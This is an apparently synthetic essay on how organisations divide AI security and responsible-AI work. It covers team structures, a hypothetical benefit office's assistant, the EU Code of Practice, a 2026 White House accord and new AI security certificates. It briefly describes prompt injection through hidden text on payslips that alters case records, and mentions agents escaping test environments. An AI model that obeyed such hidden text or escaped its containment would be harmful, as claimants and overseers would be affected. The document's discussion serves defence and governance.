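Forrester's *From Sedimentary To Strategic* offers an explanation for such gaps. Many security leaders stop redesigning their departments, which then add layers in response to breaches, new regulations and changes in technology. Forrester has a commercial interest in this explanation because it sells research on how to reorganise, but the explanation fits the survey results. A company adds another such layer if it appoints a head of AI security without changing anyone else's duties.

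### People who do the ethical work

Responsible AI work has more kinds of job than the single title "responsible AI lead" suggests. Rismani and Moon (2023), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, analysed 79 job advertisements from March 2020 to March 2022 and interviewed 14 people who held such jobs. They identified seven occupations:

| Occupation | Typical work |
|---|---|
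| Technical researcher | Studies technical problems the company needs to solve to use AI responsibly |
| Policy or social researcher | Studies company policy and assesses impacts |
| Data scientist | Builds models and tests them for fairness and transparency |
| Engineer | Builds tools to monitor problems such as bias |
| Manager | Brings responsible practices into product development |
| Director | Sets the direction for the whole company |
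| Policy analyst | Interprets laws and policies and puts them into effect |

These people study, measure, advise and persuade. Nobody in Rismani and Moon's overview has the job of refusing a launch, although a director might have enough influence to prevent one. Security engineers often have firmer authority to stop a launch, because a company can require a product to pass a security test before release. The benefit office could do the same for fairness by refusing to release a new version of the assistant if it flags handwritten payslips more often than typed ones by more than an agreed margin.

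The office is unlikely to hire seven specialists. Rismani and Moon cite research showing that often only large technology companies can afford such staff, while smaller ones use free guidance or hire consultants and auditors. A consultant can assess the identity check well, but may leave before the first excluded applicants complain.

Yener and colleagues conclude that employers often add responsibility for AI governance to existing privacy jobs, alongside some dedicated posts. They analysed 1,143 US advertisements for privacy jobs, collected between June and August 2025. More than half mentioned AI, in jobs that covered law, compliance, governance and security. The most common title was privacy counsel, with 59 advertisements, and only 28 were for privacy engineers.

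Making privacy staff responsible for the work is inexpensive, and they already know how to turn a law into a procedure. But a privacy lawyer may concentrate on whether the office can lawfully keep a bank statement and overlook applicants who have no bank account. The job advertisements show what employers asked for, but not whom they hired or what those people did. Yener and colleagues counted words and phrases automatically, so an advertisement that mentions AI is not always for a job that involves overseeing it.

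Another possibility is to train engineers to do both kinds of work. Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven practitioners, surveyed 51 and checked the results with four industry experts for *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*. They found that companies were failing to turn ethical guidelines into everyday engineering practice, and recommended "H-shaped" skills, meaning competence in both ethics and technology. Rismani and Moon cite Raji and colleagues, who warned against taking this too far and criticised the search for "ethics unicorns", programmers whom companies expect to solve social problems as well as write the software.

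The two views are compatible if dual training helps people work together. An engineer who has learned some ethics is more likely to ask who has no passport, but still needs the advice centre to answer. Rani and colleagues recruited participants through personal contacts and online forums, and just over half of survey respondents worked in ordinary software development, so the study is better evidence that a problem exists than that dual training would solve it.

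Security staff may already see part of the ethical work as their own. For *Being Responsible in Cybersecurity*, Panteli, Nthubu and Mersinas (2025) interviewed 20 people in 2024, most in senior security roles, and found five layers of responsibility, which concern technical defences, the people who use or run them, cooperation within the organisation, suppliers and partners, and society. In the benefit office, the layers would range from a filter for hidden text to the identity check's effect on the town.

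Panteli and colleagues conclude that senior leaders connect these layers. That is probably true, since a junior engineer cannot tell the fraud department to meet the advice centre. But the researchers deliberately recruited people who led security work, and leaders may overrate the importance of leadership. They also asked what responsible security should involve, so an interviewee who included society in the answer may still have no time or budget for it.

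### Three ways to arrange the specialists

| Arrangement | Strength | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| A separate unit for AI security, responsible AI or both | Specialists learn from each other and can challenge a project manager | The unit becomes a queue, or sees the project too late to change it |
| Specialists inside existing teams | They notice problems while the design is still easy to change | Each works alone, and their manager can give them other work |
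| A small central group with staff placed in the teams | The group keeps standards consistent and the placed staff know the product | Placed staff have two bosses, and nobody is sure who decides |

A separate unit can become a bottleneck in a large government department. Suppose the department runs 60 AI systems, changes each of them four times a year, and requires the unit to review every change. At three days each, the 240 reviews would take 720 working days, which is more than three people can do in a year. A unit of two people, with 440 working days between them, would finish 146 reviews. The other 94 changes would wait or go live without review.

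If staff placed in the teams reviewed routine changes and passed on one change in ten, the central group would have 24 reviews and 72 days of work. This saving depends on staff recognising which changes are not routine. For example, adding a second agent that summarises payslips for the first can give an applicant's text a route into the case records, even though the change may look minor. The central group should therefore write a short list of changes that always come to it, such as new permissions, new sources of documents and new reasons to refuse an applicant.

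Some evidence supports organising responsible innovation at the level of the research programme, between individual projects and the whole organisation. Stahl, Portillo and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing responsible innovation*, studied a British research hub that ran many projects and that EPSRC, the engineering research council, had funded since 2009. Researchers applying to the hub for project funding had to include a section on the responsible innovation challenges they expected and how they would deal with them. Stahl and colleagues interviewed researchers across the hub and related programmes, and worked closely with two projects. They concluded that the programme was crucial in interpreting responsible innovation and keeping it going from one project to the next.

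A small central group could do the same in a company. A national policy is usually too general to help a payslip project, and a project team disbands before it can pass on what it learned. However, the evidence comes from universities, and the researchers were members of the hub who wanted to strengthen responsible innovation there. Both projects had volunteered, and their funders already required them to consider the subject. The same arrangement might produce poorer results in a company whose teams would rather avoid the work.

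Staff placed in a team also need protection from its manager. If the product manager decides their pay, they may find it hard to say the product is not ready. The central group can help by writing their appraisals and letting them report problems to it directly. These staff need paid hours for the work too, which the engineers on the police smart-glasses project did not have.

None of these studies compares the three arrangements in similar organisations, so the choice depends mostly on size and on who trains the model. The benefit office has one AI assistant and needs only a trained person in its existing security team, with someone from the wider council to check the work. Its supplier has more reason to keep specialists together, since work inside the model requires rarer skills. A company with dozens of AI products would probably do best with a central group and staff placed in product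 teams, provided it settles in advance who decides when they disagree.

### When a company closes the team

A separate unit is also easy to close. Meta, Microsoft and Google all closed or divided teams that worked on responsible innovation or AI ethics between 2022 and 2024.

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2022 that Meta had disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen people who looked for possible harms in new products. Meta said most of them would continue similar work elsewhere in the company. In November 2023, The Information reported that Meta had broken up a separate Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to the group building generative AI products.

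Microsoft laid off its Ethics and Society team in early 2023, according to the newsletter Platformer. The team had helped product designers apply the company's AI principles, and had already shrunk from about 30 people to seven in a reorganisation the previous year. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's AI rules, and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams. Wired reported in January 2024 that Google had split up the Responsible Innovation team that reviewed new AI products against the company's principles, and that some of the reviewers had joined the trust and safety team.

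All three companies could say that they had moved from a separate unit to specialists inside existing teams, which is a reasonable arrangement. Decision rights are a better test of whether the change weakened the work than the number of people who remain. If a reviewer at Google could send a product back before the reorganisation, it matters whether that reviewer still can from the trust and safety team. Microsoft kept the people who wrote the rules but lost a team that helped designers follow them, and rules are much less useful to designers who have nobody to ask about them.

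*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) helps explain why such work is fragile even before a company closes the team. The researchers interviewed people whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development at technology companies, and found three obstacles. Companies organised their work around product launches, which made it hard to put ethical concerns first. They rewarded what they could count, and much of the ethics work was hard to measure. They also reorganised often, which broke the relationships staff relied on to learn about a product and persuade its makers to change it. People who raised concerns took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

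These findings suggest that placing specialists in existing teams without formal powers is risky, since a specialist who can only persuade has to start again whenever the company moves people around. A written rule that no product launches without an assessment of its social effects would outlast a reorganisation unless someone changed it. Security teams lose people in reorganisations too, but a breach gives managers an obvious reason to rebuild them, whereas an applicant who gives up on a claim causes no such alarm.

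### Duties in the EU Code and the White House accord

Governments have started to tell the largest AI developers how to divide responsibility. The more detailed scheme is in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of the most capable models and covers "systemic" risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or people losing control of a model.

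Developers who sign this chapter agree to assign four responsibilities:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervises how the company assesses and reduces the risks | A committee of the board |
| Ownership | Manages the risks and responds to serious incidents | Executives who run the relevant business, and their managers |
| Support and monitoring | Helps the owners and watches how they manage the risks | A chief risk officer or similar executive |
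| Assurance | Tells the board or another independent body whether the arrangements are adequate | Internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate |

The Code presumes that a company has divided the work properly if, among other things, the executive in charge of support and monitoring does not also run research or product development. The company must also give the people who do this work enough money, staff and computing power. As with the posts above, the people who run the business own its risks while others watch and check them. This arrangement would do little for an applicant with a handwritten payslip, because that problem would not normally count as a systemic risk.

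Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord is also voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Its four layers are controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

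The accord set no dates at first. On 3 December 2026, after a meeting with the companies, the White House published the deadlines that Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Testing and monitoring |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Independent checking |
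| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | Building controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Building controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Oversight |

The technical controls would cover incidents like those in which agents escaped their test environments. They should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. A security engineer would call this containment, although the White House describes the team and the auditor as monitoring safety.

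Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December date by signing a contract. It will also choose its own auditor, who may hope to keep the work the following year. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". That fairly describes a voluntary scheme, though an outside auditor with access to test results could still find problems that an internal team had missed or kept quiet about.

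The published commitments create posts and meetings but give little detail on who decides. They do not specify whether the internal team can delay a release or whether the board committee can stop one. The four layers also do not include hearing from people the models affect.

### Four decisions at the benefit office

The office is too small for a board committee on AI, but it can list who has the right to decide what on one page. The table assumes that the office belongs to a local council and that the council's internal auditor does not report to the head of benefits.

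| Decision | Who proposes | Who decides | Who must be consulted | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch the assistant | Project manager | Head of benefits, who accepts the residual risk in writing | Security engineer, responsible AI lead, caseworkers and advice centre | Internal auditor, before launch and three months later |
| Introduce the identity check | Fraud manager | Head of benefits | Applicants, advice centre, security engineer and council's lawyers | Internal auditor, who counts abandoned claims as well as forgeries |
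| Switch the assistant off after an attack | Anyone who notices the attack | Security officer on duty | Nobody beforehand, but the head of benefits and the supplier straight afterwards | Internal auditor, once the service is stable |
| Switch it on again | Security engineer | Head of benefits, once the CISO confirms the repair | Caseworkers and supplier | A tester who did not make the repair |

The hardest question at the launch is whether the security engineer should have a veto. Security staff get the blame for a successful attack and little credit for paying people sooner, so with a veto they may refuse too often. If they can only advise, a manager in a hurry may ignore them. The office could allow the head of benefits to overrule the engineer, but only in writing and with a copy to the council's chief executive. Most managers will think harder about a risk when a senior colleague can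 see that they accepted it. The same rule should apply to overruling the responsible AI lead, or the office will take forgery more seriously than wrongful flagging.

The geoengineering project SPICE divided the work in a similar way, with an independent panel to assess the test and the funders to decide.

The head of benefits should decide whether to use the identity check, because that person is responsible for both stopping fraud and paying people who are entitled to money. The fraud manager sees the forgeries the check catches, while the advice centre sees the clients the check turns away. The advice centre should hear about the proposal before the office buys anything, and should receive a written reply to its comments. It should not have a veto, because its staff cannot test whether an alternative would let forgers in, and they speak only for the people who come to them.

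Even after consultation, the head of benefits might introduce the check despite reading that hundreds of honest applicants would be unable to claim. The lawyers therefore need to say first whether the check is lawful, since a manager cannot accept an unlawful outcome as a residual risk. The auditor's report should then go to elected councillors, who can overrule the head of benefits and whom the applicants can vote out.

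An attack leaves no time for any of this. If the assistant starts setting incomes to zero at two in the morning, the security officer on duty should be able to switch it off without waking a manager. A false alarm would slow the office for a few hours, while a delay could affect every claim the assistant handled that night. The officer needs this permission in writing beforehand, along with a promise that nobody will punish them for a reasonable mistake.

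A long shutdown is a different decision because it makes claimants wait. Suppose the office receives 200 claims a day and can handle them all with the assistant, but only 80 by hand. Each day without the assistant leaves another 120 households waiting, or 1,200 after ten days. If overtime then raised capacity to 240 claims a day, the office would clear 40 of the backlog daily and take another 30 days to catch up. The officer's power to keep the assistant off should therefore lapse after a day unless the head of benefits confirms it. The head of benefits can also bring in extra caseworkers, or restart the assistant without its permission to edit records.

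Before a full restart, someone other than the engineer who made the repair should repeat the attack and try several variations. The office should also review every record the assistant changed after the attack began. If a payment was wrong, the head of benefits should write to the claimant, correct the amount and explain how to appeal.

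## Whether the field is ready for its own training and certificates

The benefit office needs someone on its security team who knows enough about AI to look after the assistant. The hiring manager may be unable to tell a good answer about prompt injection from a confident bad one, so they would be tempted to rely on a certificate. Universities can teach a discipline long before anyone can sensibly decide who is qualified to practise it, so how much weight a certificate deserves depends partly on how settled AI security has become.

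### What certificates are for

The National Research Council's *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* (2013), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, distinguishes certificates from certification. A certificate records that someone learned the content of a course, and usually lasts for life. Certification is based on a study of what predicts success in a job. It expires unless the holder renews it, and the certifying body can withdraw it for misconduct. A licence goes further, because the government bars anyone without one from doing the work.

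All three tell an employer something about a candidate and set a minimum standard. Certification and licences can also create a duty that doesn't depend on the employer. If a manager told the office's security engineer to delete the log of an embarrassing attack, an engineer who obeyed could lose the certification and therefore their next job. The National Research Council also lists less public-spirited aims, such as raising an occupation's status and restricting the supply of labour. Abbott's account of professions competing for territory would predict both.

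The drawbacks of certification are easy to overlook because they mostly affect people who never get an interview. Suppose 100 people apply for AI security jobs and 30 of them could do the work well. Ten applicants are certified, and eight of them are among the capable 30. An employer who considers only those ten has a much better chance of choosing well, but rejects 22 capable people without interviewing them. The National Research Council had the same worry about cybersecurity, where some of the most skilled people taught themselves.

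Exams also take time to write, so their content may be out of date by the time they appear. People who have passed may see little reason to learn anything that was not on the test.

### The 2013 criteria applied to AI security

The National Research Council recommended professionalising an occupation only if its knowledge and skills, roles and boundaries, career ladders, and ethical standards are stable and well defined, if there is credible evidence of shortcomings that professionalisation could help remedy, and if the benefits outweigh the costs. It judged cybersecurity as a whole too varied and too changeable to professionalise. The one clear exception was digital forensics, the examination of computers for evidence, because law and procedure define that work narrowly. Even in forensics, one federal organisation wanted all its examiners certified so that courts would believe them, while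 another discouraged certification because a lawyer could use a failed exam to discredit a capable expert.

AI security does not yet have stable knowledge. Britain's Cyber Security Body of Knowledge is a reference work meant to support education and training, and according to NCSC's *Cyber Security Body of Knowledge (CyBOK)*, the centre uses it to describe courses. Its guide to AI came out in July 2023, in a series for emerging topics and those "still developing broadly agreed foundations", as Cavallaro and de Cristofaro (2023), in *Security and Privacy of AI Knowledge Guide*, put it when they presented their work. The guide covers attacks on models, defences and privacy, with a good deal of mathematics. For example, it describes evasion as a search for the smallest change, δ, to an input, x, that makes a classifier, C, give a different answer:

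minimise the size of δ, subject to C(x + δ) ≠ C(x)

At the benefit office, x could be a scan of a forged payslip and C the forgery detector. The forger wants a small change so that the payslip still looks normal to a caseworker. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro add that when the input is text or software, preserving its meaning or function may matter more than keeping the change small.

Ideas like these will probably last, but the guide does not discuss prompt injection, which was still new in 2023. A student could master the guide and still not know why white text on a payslip can change a case record. A companion guide on using AI for security had a similar problem. ChatGPT had just come out, and the guide's author was anxious to keep the text from dating, according to CyBOK's *Accessible, authoritative and reliable*.

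The field's roles and boundaries are also unsettled. NIST's NICE framework gives US employers and colleges a common vocabulary for cybersecurity work. It lists AI security as a competency area (a group of related knowledge and skills) rather than a work role (a set of tasks someone is responsible for), so people in many roles can use it, from software testers to privacy staff. Prebil (2024), a NIST analyst, described plans for the competency area that covered both securing AI systems and using AI in security work.

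The definition has already changed. An earlier version, which CISA reproduces, covered securing AI against cyberattacks, keeping it contained, and reducing the threat from AI or users with malicious intent. In December 2025, NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) redefined the area as the ability to understand AI systems and use them securely, in a way that "maximizes AI's benefits while minimizing potential negative risks". The old wording is a better fit for the engineer who protects the benefit office's assistant, while the new wording would also suit a caseworker who knows not to paste bank statements into a public chatbot.

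With the new definition, NIST published 70 statements of knowledge and 20 of skill. Of these 90, 52 were already in the framework. That suggests a large overlap with ordinary security work, although a count of statements doesn't measure how hard each one is to learn. NIST's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce* had said that AI might require new or revised work roles. NIST added a role for managing supply chain risk to the framework in April 2026, but its *Change Logs* record no role for AI security.

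Career paths in AI security come from the rest of the security field. The main new certificates build on older ones, so specialists usually start in general security work. A machine-learning engineer who knows how to find poisoned data has no equally clear path into AI security.

Ethical standards are partly in place. The Association for Computing Machinery, the IEEE Computer Society and the security body ISC2 all have codes of conduct that cover much of the work. But these codes are too general to settle what a security engineer owes an honest applicant whom an identity check rejects.

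AI security comes closest to meeting the requirement for evidence of shortcomings. Most of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed, and most of the security chiefs IANS surveyed, had neglected testing. Training could help the practitioners, but the security chiefs may need money and authority more than training. Loukides (2026) similarly argued in *The State of AI Security*, an October article for the technology publisher O'Reilly, that defenders need new policies, budgets and ways of thinking as well as AI tools.

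AI security therefore fails most of the 2013 tests for a profession. A licence would be especially premature. The National Research Council pointed out that a licensed civil engineer can state with some certainty that a bridge will stand under given conditions, and that no equivalent knowledge existed for software security. No engineer could honestly sign a statement that a language model will resist every prompt injection, but they could certify that the assistant has no permission to edit records.

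A narrower job might qualify sooner, as digital forensics did. Independent auditing of AI companies is one candidate, since the White House accord requires outside auditors and the public has few other ways to check the companies' work. ISACA, an association for security managers and auditors, already offers a separate certificate in auditing AI. But auditors would first need an agreed procedure like the one digital forensics had, and AI auditing mostly lacks one.

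### What the new certificates test

ISACA launched its Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) certificate in 2025. According to ISACA's *Secure the Potential of Enterprise AI* (2025), candidates need an active CISM or CISSP, both established certifications for experienced security staff. They also need experience in security or advisory work and some experience with AI systems. A machine-learning engineer with neither certification cannot qualify, however much they know about attacks on models.

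ISACA's AAISM exam has 90 questions. According to ISACA's *What is covered on the AAISM exam?*, governance makes up 31% of the exam, risk management another 31%, and technologies and controls 38%. Much of the exam is therefore about running a security programme, which suits a head of AI security better than someone who has to repair a model.

CompTIA, a trade association that certifies technology workers, launched its SecAI+ certificate on 17 February 2026. The exam lasts an hour and has up to 60 questions, some of them practical tasks. CompTIA recommends three to four years of IT experience and at least two years of hands-on security experience, and suggests an earlier security certificate or equivalent. In *CompTIA SecAI+*, ACI Learning, which sells training for the exam, gives the price as $359 and describes the certificate as an addition to older ones.

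ISC2, which runs the CISSP, has added AI to its existing exams instead. SiliconANGLE's *ISC2 brings AI security into the heart of cybersecurity certifications* (2026) reported in April that ISC2's AI guidance covered all its certifications. By September, ISC2 (2026) had mapped AI content across more than 50 areas of cybersecurity and 200 tasks. This approach treats AI security as part of ordinary security work and has the advantage of reaching people who would never take a specialist exam.

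The two reference works and two specialist certificates compare as follows:

| Scheme | What it covers | Who can use or take it | Ethics and effects on the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE competency area | 90 statements of knowledge and skill, with no exam | Employers, teachers and learners | The definition mentions "negative risks" but not who bears them |
| Body of Knowledge guide | Attacks on models, defences and privacy, with no exam | Anyone, free of charge | It leaves fairness to later editions and calls ethical and social effects under-explored |
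| AAISM | Governance, risk management and controls | Holders of CISM or CISSP with relevant experience | One topic covers privacy, ethics, trust and safety, and the listed tasks include impact assessments |
| SecAI+ | Securing AI, using it in security work, and governance | People with the recommended experience | The skills include "ethical and compliant AI adoption" |

Ethics has a place in both certificates, but probably a small one. AAISM groups privacy, ethics, trust and safety as one of five topics under technologies and controls. If ISACA divided that part's questions equally among the topics, about seven of the exam's 90 would cover these four subjects combined, and a candidate could probably get them all wrong and still pass. This estimate may understate the ethical content, because ISACA's 22 listed tasks also include ensuring responsible use, assessing impacts and arranging human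 oversight of AI output. None of the tasks mentions consulting the people an AI system affects. *CompTIA SecAI+ (SECAI)*, an outline from the training company Fast Lane, places ethical adoption alongside compliance, so candidates might study it mainly as a matter of following rules.

In the Body of Knowledge guide, Cavallaro and De Cristofaro acknowledge this gap. They call for more work linking attacks and defences with regulation, and warn that differential privacy can reduce accuracy for minorities. Their warning would alert an engineer to a possible harm, but it would not lead them to ask applicants what papers they have.

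Some courses and job descriptions devote more space to social effects. Harper College (2024) set out AI teaching units for cybersecurity students that include measures of fairness and bias in training data. The US Defense Department's workforce framework has an "AI Risk & Ethics Specialist", who assesses technical and social risks from the design or purchase of an AI system to its use, and who must be skilled in identifying AI security risks (DoD Cyber Exchange, *AI Risk & Ethics Specialist*). The department has thus defined an ethics job that includes some security, almost the reverse of what the certifiers have done.

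The certifiers are defining AI security with some of the content of responsible innovation but little of its method. Candidates have to anticipate harm in impact assessments, but the published task list leaves out inclusion, the part of responsible innovation that would involve the advice centre.

### Moving early or waiting

Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the training body SANS, argues for urgency in his newsletter, robtlee73. He thinks AI security is roughly where computer security was in 1997, when the people who protected networks were mostly system administrators. The title of CISO did not become widespread until the mid-2000s, and US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, dates from 2009. By his count, a workforce structure took 15 to 20 years to form around the commercial internet. He writes that "we don't get 15 years this time" because organisations are adopting AI faster and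 attackers are already active.

Lee's history is a good argument for teaching people quickly, but it also counts against fixing job requirements now. He says nobody could have mapped out the CISO's job in 1998, because the problems that created it were not yet clear. An exam written that year for the security jobs of 2008 would have tested the wrong things. Lee also says that nobody, himself included, knows whether AI security is a new field or an extension of the old one.

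Nair (2026), in *The Shared Language Needed to Secure and Govern AI Systems*, has a more modest reason to act. She values certificates because they can give security staff, engineers and managers a common vocabulary and repeatable methods. She suggests a course of study that includes testing models for bias and building a small model, which would be useful preparation for the benefit office's engineer. But Nair's list of possible certificates spans security, governance, privacy and cloud computing, so colleagues who each chose a different one might not learn the same vocabulary.

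Training bodies benefit when AI security seems urgent. Lee's article ends by promoting a SANS conference, and an organization that issues a new certificate earns exam fees and gains customers for its courses. CompTIA's *Professionalizing the National Cyber Workforce* says that CompTIA also took part in the 2013 study, though the study's cautious findings suggest that certifiers did not dictate them. These interests don't make the new exams bad, but it is too early to know whether people who hold SecAI+ or AAISM protect AI systems better than people who don't, because SecAI+ is less than a year old and AAISM is not much older.

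The certifiers have tried to deal with knowledge going out of date. CompTIA expects to retire the present SecAI+ exam about three years after its launch, and AAISM holders must renew every three years, according to O*NET OnLine's *Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM)*. ISACA says its exams concentrate on core knowledge that will remain relevant for the foreseeable future. That is sensible for topics such as limiting permissions, but three years is a long time for work inside a model. Exam outlines can also be slow to change. The September 2026 revision of ISC2's entry-level exam outline was the first major one since August 2022, although ISC2 (2026) had updated individual questions in between.

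AI is also changing the jobs that certificates lead to. *Hiring for the AI Era* (Coker, 2026) reports an analysis by the AI Workforce Consortium, an industry group founded by Cisco. Advertised cybersecurity jobs across the G7 countries rose by 9.5% in the six months to March 2026. Senior vacancies grew by 65% and junior ones by 5.9%. In a separate ISC2 survey, 56% of security professionals said AI had reduced the need for entry-level staff over the past year. ISC2 sells an entry-level certificate, so it had little to gain from that answer.

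These figures do not show that demand for AI security specialists is rising. More than a quarter of the advertisements asked for AI skills, but those could include using AI to sort security alerts as well as protecting AI systems. The figures also end in March and combine seven countries, so they do not show how vacancies in the United States have changed since then.

AI creates a problem for certificates that expect years of experience, because it can now sort alerts and write reports, the tasks from which junior staff have traditionally learned. Kam Karaji, who runs cybersecurity for the US National Football League, told Coker that this routine work teaches people how systems behave and how attackers think. If employers stop hiring juniors and also demand a specialist certificate that requires an older certificate, fewer people will be able to earn either one. The National Research Council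 warned in 2013 that automation could shift demand towards senior jobs.

For now, the best policy is to teach AI security widely and keep certificates voluntary. The National Research Council similarly suggested encouraging cybersecurity certification without requiring it while the field was still developing. Short courses are easier to replace than professional standards, and colleges can add the fairness material that the exams cover only briefly.

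The benefit office can also test candidates itself. It could give each candidate an afternoon with a copy of the assistant and a folder of invented payslips, one with hidden text and several written by hand. An experienced engineer from another council could mark the results. A good candidate would find the hidden text and remove the assistant's permission to edit records. A better one would also notice how many of the handwritten payslips the assistant had flagged, and ask to speak to someone who knew the applicants.
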